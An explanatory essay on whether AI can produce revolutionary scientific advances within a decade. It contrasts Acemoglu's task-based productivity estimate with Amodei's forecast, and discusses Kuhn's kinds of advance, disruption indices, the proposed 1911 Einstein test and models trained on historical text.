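# Whether AI can produce revolutionary advances in science within ten years, and why such advances are hard to model

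## The question and where it comes from

Economists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much AI will speed up science, and how soon. The answer affects forecasts of economic growth, because new scientific knowledge is one of the main sources of long-run growth. Much of the argument goes back to a sentence by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimated what AI would add to the American economy over ten years. Near the start, he set aside any "revolutionary effects by changing the process of science".

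The best-known AI systems today are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then reason through problems and write both prose and computer code. As of late 2026, they also work as agents that carry out long jobs with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Scientists also use specialised models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks.

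Scientists already use AI widely. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half reported using some form of AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. But saving time is very different from making revolutionary advances, which are what Acemoglu left out.

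### What Acemoglu excluded, and why

He gave two reasons. The first was that advances on that scale did "not seem likely" to come within ten years. The second was that much of the debate he was joining dealt with AI taking over existing tasks or helping people do them. The investment bank Goldman Sachs, for instance, had forecast that AI would raise world output by 7 percent and add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade. Acemoglu wanted to test such forecasts by considering the same kinds of effects. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average cost saving, and estimated that total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, would rise by no more than 0.66 percent over the whole ten years.

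He accepted that AI had already contributed to science. His examples of what he was excluding were advances in protein folding and the new crystal structures that DeepMind had discovered, both of which existed when he wrote. He doubted whether such results would become large enough to matter for the whole economy by the end of the decade.

Acemoglu also makes the same assumption in his equations. Two terms in the model could rise if AI made scientists and inventors much better at their work. One multiplies the whole economy's output, and the other multiplies the productivity of all capital. When he works out how investment would respond to AI, he grants that such changes "may occur in the future" but holds both terms constant for ten years. He therefore assumes, without estimating it, that the contribution of AI-improved science is zero.

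So the 0.66 percent, which he calls an upper bound, is a bound on the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply. He says the formula holds as long as AI's effects come through task-level savings. Readers who quote the figure as a limit on everything AI could do in a decade leave out that condition.

Two more years of AI progress have changed Daron Acemoglu's forecast only a little. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he still expected total factor productivity (TFP) to rise by roughly 0.55 percent over the decade. He said very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at essentially all tasks. A month later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen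 asked whether he would revise his numbers. Acemoglu said he would raise them "a little bit, but not radically". The models had advanced faster than he expected, he said, but the applications that ordinary businesses need had developed slowly.

That answer concerns business adoption and does little to settle the scientific question. He sounded warmer about science, calling computational biology "super exciting", but said that none of the companies doing interesting AI-based drug discovery were using large language models. The survey and usage data suggest that the division between language models and specialised models is less clean. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use the two together, with language models handling general analysis, coding and manuscripts while specialised models supply predictions and data for a particular field.

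### The opposite forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a very different view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), the same year that Acemoglu's paper appeared in the journal *Economic Policy*. Amodei predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, which he called a "compressed 21st century". He wrote that this might include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

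In his view, a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. The gene-editing technique CRISPR is one of his examples. His forecast assumes that AI could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, which he called a guess. He wrote that he had used no rigorous method to compile the list of cures and that its details would almost certainly prove wrong. He also thought the limits set by experiments ruled out a century of progress in a single year.

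The forecast is also conditional, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when what Amodei calls "powerful AI" exists. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The systems of late 2026 meet parts of that description (they can prove unsolved theorems, for example), but meeting all of it at once is much harder.

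Other heads of AI companies have made similar forecasts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that designing a drug, which now takes about ten years, might take months or even weeks. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast his and Amodei's views with Acemoglu's. They advise discounting the executives' forecasts somewhat, since the executives may be too optimistic and can raise money more easily when investors expect quick results. That seems a fair reason to give the forecasts less weight, though it does not show that they are wrong.

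### Where AI enters the economy

Agrawal and colleagues give the most useful explanation of why well-informed people disagree so widely. They compare Acemoglu with Charles Jones, another leading growth economist, who has asked how much danger would be justified if AI raised economic growth to something like 10 percent a year. (Jones posed this as a thought experiment, not a forecast.) Agrawal and colleagues argue that the two economists place AI in different equations. Acemoglu puts it in the production of goods and services, where machines take over tasks from workers. Jones puts it in the idea production function, which gives the rate of new ideas from the amount of research and the existing stock of ideas.

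Whether a model treats AI as making existing work cheaper or as improving research matters more than any number put in afterwards. Handling customer complaints more cheaply saves money only on complaints, while a better way of finding ideas can improve every industry that uses them, and the new ideas may help researchers find more.

Agrawal and colleagues write that Acemoglu dismisses the second route altogether. This slightly overstates his view, since he allows for it after the decade. Within the decade the description is accurate, because his model, unlike the other side's, has no place for AI in the production of knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept that AI is already changing how scientists search for ideas and designs, but they expect human judgment and slow stages such as clinical trials to limit the total effect for some time.

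### Unlikely, or hard to model

The first question is whether AI will produce revolutionary advances in science within ten years. The second is whether anyone can model the size and timing of such advances well enough to include them in a forecast. A "revolutionary advance" may be a new theory, the solution of a famous problem, a new method or a lasting rise in the pace of science, and the answers may differ among the four.

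Acemoglu's first reason for the exclusion was that large-scale advances seemed unlikely, which concerns only whether they will come. He did not say that advances in science would be hard to measure, though he gave that reason for another omission in the paper. His estimate also leaves out the wholly new tasks and products that AI may create, as electricity and the internet did, partly because their effect is "much harder to measure". He called this the most parochial of his three reasons for that omission and put more weight on the industry's lack of interest in creating such tasks.

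The two reasons justify different things. A forecaster can ignore an unlikely event when looking for the single most probable outcome, but not when averaging over all outcomes, unless the event's effect would also be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of a scientific advance that raises TFP by 10 percent within the decade. The most probable outcome includes no such advance, but the chance of one adds 1 percent (10 percent of 10 percent) to the average, which is more than the 0.66 percent from all the tasks in Acemoglu's estimate.

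An event that is hard to model can have any probability. A forecaster might feel sure that AI will transform the search for new materials and still have no sound way to estimate the effect on national output. It is then more honest to leave the effect out and say that its size is unknown than to enter zero, which would claim that there is no effect. Agrawal and colleagues point out that it is easy to build models of scientific search in which growth explodes, and they choose to rule out such results in their own model as a form of discipline. If modest changes in an assumption can move predicted growth from almost nothing to an explosion, a model's result mostly depends on that assumption.

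Each reason also has to be judged on different evidence. A run of major discoveries before 2034 would count against the claim that revolutionary advances are "unlikely", but it would not make them any easier to model.

### Productivity, levels and growth rates

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the usual measure of technical progress because it excludes growth that comes from using more labour or machines. A bakery that makes 3 percent more bread with the same staff and ovens has raised its TFP by 3 percent. If it makes more bread only because it bought another oven, its TFP may not have changed.

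In an economy with a fixed workforce, growth in output equals growth in TFP plus capital's share of income times growth in the capital stock, so forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of output, are higher than forecasts of TFP. Acemoglu takes capital's share to be 0.43. If the capital stock grows in step with output, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent becomes a GDP gain of 0.66 ÷ (1 − 0.43), or about 1.16 percent. Comparing one forecaster's TFP figure with another's GDP figure makes their disagreement look larger or smaller than it is.

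A bigger source of confusion is the difference between a level effect, a one-time rise in output, and a growth effect, a rise in the growth rate of output. American productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. The table shows three paths, each starting from an index of 100. In the first, productivity grows at 2 percent a year. The second adds a one-time gain of 0.66 percent, complete by the tenth year. In the third, growth doubles to 4 percent, which Agrawal and colleagues would already regard as transformational.

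| Year | 2% growth | 2% growth plus a one-time 0.66% | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 122.7 | 148.0 |
| 20 | 148.6 | 149.6 | 219.1 |
| 30 | 181.1 | 182.3 | 324.3 |

The one-time gain leaves productivity permanently 0.66 percent above the first path. Doubled growth opens a gap of 21 percent after ten years and 79 percent after thirty. While the one-time gain is still arriving, it looks like slightly faster growth. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, spread over the decade, adds about 0.064 percentage points a year to growth until the decade ends. Ten years of statistics may therefore not be enough to distinguish a long one-time adjustment from a lasting change in the growth rate.

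A ten-year total is also easy to mistake for an annual rate. Cowen suggested to Acemoglu that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as computers had done in the late 1990s. Over ten years that compounds to about 5 percent, nearly eight times Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.66 percent. The range of outcomes becomes wide when a model includes innovation as well as automation. In the modest scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a point to annual GDP growth by 2030, while in the extreme one growth reaches 15 percent a year. The paper does not present these scenarios as predictions.

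Amodei's forecast fits none of these columns because it concerns progress in biology and medicine. A treatment that gave retired people ten more healthy years would be a major scientific advance, but it would raise total factor productivity (TFP) only to the extent that it raised measured output for a given amount of labour and capital. In principle, Amodei could be largely right about medicine even if Acemoglu is roughly right about productivity.

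### Which ten years

Acemoglu told Cowen that his forecast covers 2024 to 2034, so about two of its ten years have passed. Someone who asks today what AI will do for science in the next ten years means 2026 to 2036. The later window is more favorable to people who expect rapid change, because it replaces two years of weaker systems with two years of stronger ones. A discovery in 2035 would fulfill a forecast made now without contradicting Acemoglu's.

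Amodei's period has no fixed dates because it starts when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 he thought that could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. If it had come in 2026, his 5 to 10 years would end between 2031 and 2036, and much of that range lies beyond Acemoglu's horizon. An arrival in 2030 would move the end to between 2035 and 2040. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further off. So if little had changed by 2034, that would support Acemoglu without refuting Amodei, who could reply that his period had started late.

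The economic effect of a scientific advance can also come years after the advance itself. Acemoglu told Cowen that the productivity boom of the late 1990s came from investments firms had been making for the previous 20 years. If the delay were even half as long, a revolutionary advance in 2033 might barely show in the productivity figures for 2034.

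## What counts as a revolutionary advance

Acemoglu did not define the "revolutionary effects" he set aside, and people who argue about them often mean different things. A physicist may think of relativity, while a biologist may think of a tool that saves months of laboratory work. The best-known account of scientific revolutions is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn.

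Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science. The members of a field share a paradigm, which is a set of theories, model solutions and standards, and they solve puzzles within it, such as measuring a constant more exactly or applying a law to a new case. When a result does not fit, they usually set it aside, because most such anomalies turn out to have ordinary explanations. If serious anomalies pile up, the field enters a crisis. Researchers begin to doubt the paradigm and propose rivals, and the community may adopt one of them, a change Kuhn called a revolution.

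Physicists of the late nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the small differences in light's travel time that the Earth's motion through the ether should cause, and found nothing of the expected size. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how many physicists kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz repaired the theory by proposing that objects became shorter as they moved through the ether, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 explained the same result by replacing the old framework with one that didn't need an ether.

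Much of what Amodei forecasts is hard to place in Kuhn's scheme. Kuhn wrote mainly about theories and gave much less attention to new tools. He barely discussed mathematics, where old theorems stay true after mathematicians adopt a new framework, and he offered no measure of how fast science advances. He even doubted that finding a cure for cancer was a puzzle in his sense, since a puzzle must have a solution and a cure might not exist.

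### Four kinds of advance

Each of the four kinds of revolutionary advance can happen without the others.

A theory change replaces the basic concepts of a field with a new framework. In 1543 Copernicus put the Sun at the center of the universe instead of the Earth. He used much the same geometry and observations as earlier astronomers, and his tables were not clearly more accurate, so for decades his theory was little more than a change of concepts.

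Solving a famous problem means answering a question that someone stated in advance and that had resisted long effort. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. According to *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot 2026), the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. But the tools already existed, and the result did not change the basic concepts of geometry.

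A change of method is a new tool or procedure that alters how researchers in a field do their daily work. The polymerase chain reaction, invented in the 1980s, lets a laboratory make millions of copies of a stretch of DNA in a few hours. It transformed genetics and forensic science without overturning a theory.

A change of pace is a large, lasting rise in the rate at which science as a whole advances. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims for such a change. Jeannot reports that the programme's goal is to double scientific productivity within ten years by using AI agents throughout the research cycle. If thousands of laboratories finished their ordinary projects in half the time, the programme could succeed without one discovery that Kuhn would have called revolutionary.

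### Testing the definitions

The table applies the four definitions to one older case and three that involve AI.

| Case | Theory change | Famous problem | Change of method | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity (1915) | Yes | Partly | Little at first | No |
| AlphaFold's protein predictions | No | Disputed | Yes | Not by itself |
| DeepMind's predicted crystals | No | No | Possibly | No |
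| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Not yet known | Yes | Not yet known | No |

General relativity replaced the idea that gravity is a force with the idea that matter curves space and time. It also explained a shift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century that had puzzled astronomers for decades. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that physicists also wanted a successful prediction of something new, and got it when astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. A theory change in physics therefore has at least two dates, one for the proposal and one for the evidence that persuades people.

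A proposal from November 2026 has reached only the first. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, worked with the company's GPT-6 Astra model on an 83-page paper about quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics. The approach reproduces a standard formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports mixed reactions, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". RBC-Ukraine's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* adds that the theory so far describes only empty space, and that researchers don't yet know whether it makes measurable predictions that differ from those of its rivals. It is a candidate for theory change, as are several older theories of quantum gravity devised without AI.

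AlphaFold clearly changed how biologists work. For many proteins, it does well at a famous problem that biologists had wanted to solve for about fifty years, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. It does not solve the related problem of explaining how the chain folds up. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics and related fields into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. It classes AlphaFold as a capability and general relativity as a framework. Its table of examples has only a question mark where a new framework discovered by AI would go.

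DeepMind's crystal structures meet the fewest definitions of a revolutionary advance. The company's GNoME system produced a list of about 2.2 million new structures, most of which are only predictions. The list will count as a change of method if it changes how chemists search for materials.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics, so the proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude found in November 2026 easily meets that definition. Whether it also brought new theory is disputed. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). James Maynard of Oxford said it was "too early to say" how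 much of the proof builds theory and how much uses existing techniques (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). Alpöge's announcement, reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, suggests some of each, describing the proof as a descendant of an earlier argument for a related problem, combined with new ideas from Fourier analysis. That sounds closer to Tao's new connection than to a new type of mathematics, but the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code and mathematicians have only begun to read it.

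### Measuring revolution by citations

Judgments like these are slow and experts disagree about them, so some researchers have tried to replace them with a number. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) uses the disruption index, which is based on the idea that a revolutionary paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on.

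To score a paper, sort the later papers into groups. Let *F* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1, for a paper that later papers always cite together with its sources, to +1, for one that has completely replaced its sources in later citations. Suppose that in the five years after a study is published, five papers cite it but not its sources, two cite both, and three cite only the sources. The study's score is (5 − 2) / 10, or 0.3.

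Park, Leahey and Funk analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that the average five-year disruption score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. Many readers took this as evidence that science was running out of revolutions.

If a database has lost a paper's reference list, nobody can appear to cite its references, so *B* and *R* are both zero and the score is automatically a perfect 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) found many such papers, especially among older ones. As record-keeping improved, these false perfect scores became rarer and the average fell. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a decline remains when they leave those papers out.

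The second reason is that reference lists have grown longer and there are more papers, which Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) call citation inflation. If the number of papers that cite only the sources in the example above rises from 3 to 20, the score drops from 0.3 to 3/27, or 0.11, even though the study's influence is the same. At least part of the reported decline therefore reflects how scientists publish and how databases record what they publish.

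Even with perfect data, the index would miss some of the advances that matter here. Park, Leahey and Funk's own examples include the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which scores 0.62, and a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which scores −0.22. The Kohn–Sham paper gave chemists and physicists a practical way to calculate the behaviour of electrons, which became one of the most widely used methods in both fields. By any ordinary standard it changed how they worked, but the index classes it as consolidating earlier work because authors cite it together with its predecessor. The five-year version of the index also needs five years of citations, so it cannot properly score results from 2026 until 2031.

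### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI can produce a theory change. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports his view that solving an equation or a conjecture is not enough and that AI would need to produce groundbreaking conjectures itself.

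The idea is older than Hassabis's version. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposed giving a machine everything known before special relativity and asking it for an equivalent theory. Its safeguards included a committee to review the training and a ban on hints in the prompt. The ban on hints matters because someone who asks for a theory of gravity that fits with special relativity has already supplied the question, and choosing the question was part of Einstein's achievement. Shalyt and colleagues think posing the right question is the main skill that AI in physics lacks.

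The cutoff date also matters because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the starting idea of his theory of gravity, that a person in a closed room cannot distinguish gravity from steady acceleration. Mathematicians had also worked out the geometry of curved spaces that he would need. A system with a 1911 cutoff would still have to do what took Einstein four more years of very hard work. Jeannot's version has a 1905 cutoff and requires the system to produce special relativity, so it tests more of the initial change of concepts.

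Elon Musk has objected that the test sets the bar too high for human-level AI, since Einstein was an extreme exception among humans. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he thinks it defines superintelligence instead. He seems right that an AI could fail the test and still be at human level, since nearly every working physicist would fail it, and many of them still make important discoveries.

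### Models trained on old text

The test won't work on today's leading models because their training data includes many accounts of relativity. Several groups have therefore trained new models only on historical text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) used a small model trained on books published from 1880 to 1914, at a cost of about $1,440. The model imitated period style well but wrote less coherently than a modern system. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) announced the release of a much larger model trained on English text from before 1931. The blogger Simon Willison notes that this report cites Hassabis's question among the research aims for such models.

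The most detailed account is *A Language Model from 1913*, in which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with other historical models on tests of historical events, common sense, following instructions and grade-school science. The table shows the science scores. The questions are multiple choice, mostly with four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

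| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

*AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026, slide 12) states without qualification that current AI cannot pass Hassabis's test. This is probably correct, but nobody has yet trained a strong enough system on old text to make the test informative. A model that barely beats guessing on harder school science will not derive general relativity, and its failure does not show what a capable system could do.

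Scarce data is the main reason. TypewriterLM's collection holds about 54 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, nearly 300 times as many. Books make up almost all of TypewriterLM's collection, and the Royal Society's scientific papers make up only 0.13 percent. The collection is also entirely in English, while Einstein and many of the people he relied on published in German, French or Italian. Scanning and translating more old documents would help, but the supply of text written before 1913 is fixed.

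Another problem is that later knowledge can leak into models trained on old text. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie could name the American president of 1936 despite its 1930 cutoff. Their own model contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced that leak to library records that date a journal by the year it began, which let later volumes through the filter. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the developer of GPT-1900 had to build a separate version for physics because the standard one included some later data. Modern knowledge can also enter after the initial training, when developers use a modern model to write the examples that teach an old-text model to answer questions.

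Luo and colleagues measured leakage of at most 0.9 percent of later events, even by their looser standard. That would be tolerable for most historical research, but it might not be for the 1911 test, because one stray article about curved space could reveal the answer. A larger collection would make a more capable model but would be harder to clean.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and give them to modern models, rather than using old text. They can therefore test strong systems, but a strong system may recognise a famous result even when it is reworded. This can't happen with problems that nobody has solved yet, which is one reason the mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence than any rediscovery so far.

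### Whether AI is confined to existing frameworks

Many researchers expect AI to speed up normal science and leave theory change to people. Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, supports this view by arguing that language models learn from what people have already written, so they can only recombine it. Jeannot concludes that a language model could not have produced special relativity, because the theory required abandoning the old concepts of space and time, and recombining old concepts cannot do that.

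AI models no longer learn only from existing text. Developers also train them by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, rewarding whatever works, so a model can find solutions that no text contains. But this training favours problems with clear answers, which may be a limitation. Physicists gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a world-class expert most of a day. It solved 49, and some of the answers that the physicists first marked wrong turned out to be right. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), however, the problems called for known methods. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, John Sous, a physicist at Yale, says that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but that interesting physics starts with something confusing.

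A deeper problem with the claim about recombination is that the word can cover almost anything. General relativity combined Einstein's idea about gravity and acceleration with a geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had developed decades earlier. If that counts as recombination, recombination can produce a theory change. Otherwise, Jeannot needs a further reason to think that language models are limited to recombining.

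In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides reasoning into induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (working out what follows from premises) and abduction (inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts). He argues that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction but has no mechanism for abduction. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had too few relevant observations to reach it by finding patterns in them.

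Zahavy wrote in January 2026, before the year's largest mathematical results. In Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, Claude suggested a surprising construction that worked. That looks like an inspired guess, which is part of what Zahavy means by abduction. But Claude was guessing how to reach a known goal, and a proof checker could confirm the result. Inventing a principle of nature is harder, since an experiment that would confirm it may be years away.

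Another worry is that models are trained to agree with what is already accepted. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, says he was an excellent student but then a mediocre researcher, because he found it so hard to question what he had learned. He fears that today's models are good students with the same weakness. Shalyt and colleagues make a related point about prediction systems such as AlphaFold. Kuhn's revolutions begin with a crisis in a theory, but these systems make predictions without stating a theory, so no such crisis can occur. When they make errors, their developers simply retrain them. This objection is weaker against language models, which can write down equations and assumptions for others to challenge.

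No AI system has yet produced a theory change that scientists accept, but the record is too short to prove much. If physics had three theory changes a century, a rate invented for illustration, even an AI that matched the whole profession would have about a 91 percent chance of producing none in its first three years. The arguments give good reason to think that theory change will be the hardest of the four advances for AI. They do not show that it is impossible, and they barely apply to the other three.

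### The sense a ten-year forecast needs

Acemoglu's phrase "changing the process of science" describes a change of method or pace much better than a change of theory. Changes of method or pace could also affect productivity soonest. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to have immediate practical uses. Engineers launched the first GPS satellites, whose clocks need corrections from general relativity, more than sixty years after Einstein published the theory.

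A change of method matters to the whole economy only if it reaches enough of science or a large enough industry. If a new tool doubles the output of a field that does 5 percent of all research, total research output rises by 5 percent. A change in the overall pace of research has to come from tools that work across many fields, or from a few tools in the fields that matter most for production. An economist forecasting productivity to 2034 therefore needs to know how much research as a whole will speed up, and can mostly ignore whether a machine could have made Einstein's discoveries.

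The date a research speedup starts matters almost as much as its size. If research doubled its pace in 2026 and kept it up, by 2034 it would have gained eight extra years of progress at the old rate. If the doubling came in 2031, the gain would be only three years, and industry would have had little time to use it.

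## What estimates of task automation measure and leave out

Acemoglu's 0.66 percent estimate comes from a task-based model, which treats the economy as a list of tasks, such as answering a customer's email or writing a sales report. Firms give each task to workers or to machines and software, whichever costs less. The estimate includes only two of the ways AI can raise productivity in this model: taking over a task and helping workers do it better.

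To get from single tasks to the whole economy, he used a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In his version of it:

gain in TFP = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

Under Hulten's theorem, if a task accounts for 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 0.2 percent. Economists can calculate this without knowing how firms will rearrange their work afterwards. The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which firms already use workers and machines where they are worth most, so moving a few of them after a small improvement adds almost nothing.

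### How Acemoglu reached 0.66 percent

Nobody has directly measured the formula's inputs. To estimate the share of tasks, Acemoglu started from work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had asked GPT-4 to rate how far AI could do each of 19,265 tasks in a database of American occupations. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. The exposed tasks made up 20 percent of the total when weighted by wages, and he treated that figure as their share of GDP.

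AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than a worker. Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that computer vision, software that interprets images, would save money in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied that figure to every kind of AI because he had no other source, and admitted that this was "not an innocuous step".

For the savings he averaged two experiments. ChatGPT had made people about 40 percent faster at short writing tasks, and an AI assistant had made customer-service workers about 14 percent faster, so he took 27 percent as the saving in labour costs. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the affected industries, which reduces the overall saving to 14.4 percent. The calculation is then:

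- Share of GDP affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046
- Average cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144
- Gain in TFP over ten years: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

He left out a third experiment, in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster with an AI assistant, because the task was unusually well suited to AI. Including it would raise his estimate from 0.66 to 0.89 percent, but he still thought the lower figure was more likely too high than too low. Fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms often need many years to reorganise around a new technology.

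### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu also thought the experiments had tested work that suits AI especially well. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome, as boiling an egg does. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard to learn because the answer depends on the patient's history and doctors have no large record of correct diagnoses. An AI system would mostly have to copy what doctors do, so he expected it to perform about as well as an average doctor.

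He classified 73 percent of the exposed work as easy and kept the 14.4 percent saving for it. For the hard tasks there was almost no evidence, so he assumed a labour saving of 7 percent, half the customer-service figure, which becomes 3.7 percent of total costs. Splitting the 4.6 percent of GDP in this way gives

(3.34% × 14.4%) + (1.26% × 3.7%) = 0.48% + 0.05% = 0.53%

Tasks that are "easy" in this sense can be hard for people, so some very demanding scientific work may suit AI better than diagnosing a cough does. In a footnote, Acemoglu says that AlphaFold's problem was partly hard, because so many factors affect a protein's shape, and partly easy, because researchers could observe the right answer. With enough computing power, AI could therefore do better than people. The same applies to a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

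### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula. The table compares Acemoglu's inputs with the lowest, central and highest values they considered reasonable.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share profitable | Labour cost saving | Labour's share of costs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
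| Aghion and Bunel, lowest | 18.5% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.65% |
| Aghion and Bunel, central | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest | 68% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 12.4% |

Aghion and Bunel's central estimate adds about 0.68 percentage points a year to TFP growth, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. The biggest difference is in exposure. Their 60 percent exposure figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and it measures a share of tasks, which they assume is close to a share of GDP. They raise the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate to 50 percent because they expect computing costs to keep falling by 22 percent a year. Their larger estimate of labour savings includes the programming experiment and a later result from the customer-service study, where the gain grew to about 25 percent after a few months.

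Neither set of inputs is clearly right. Acemoglu's 23 percent assumes that AI will be no cheaper to use in ten years. That is hard to defend, though he calculates that costs falling by 10 percent a year would raise his result only to about 0.9 percent. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent is also questionable, because work that involves abilities AI has may still include a lot that it can't do. They state that they left out AI's effect on the production of ideas, so economists' estimates can differ tenfold even without accounting for science.

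Later estimates fall between the extremes. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth*, which accounts for how quickly firms adopt AI and how industries supply one another, puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (2025) puts it at about 1.1 percentage points a year, based on its model Claude's estimates of the time Claude saved in 100,000 conversations. That figure assumes that every firm adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company later halved its forecast after accounting for the tasks at which Claude failed.

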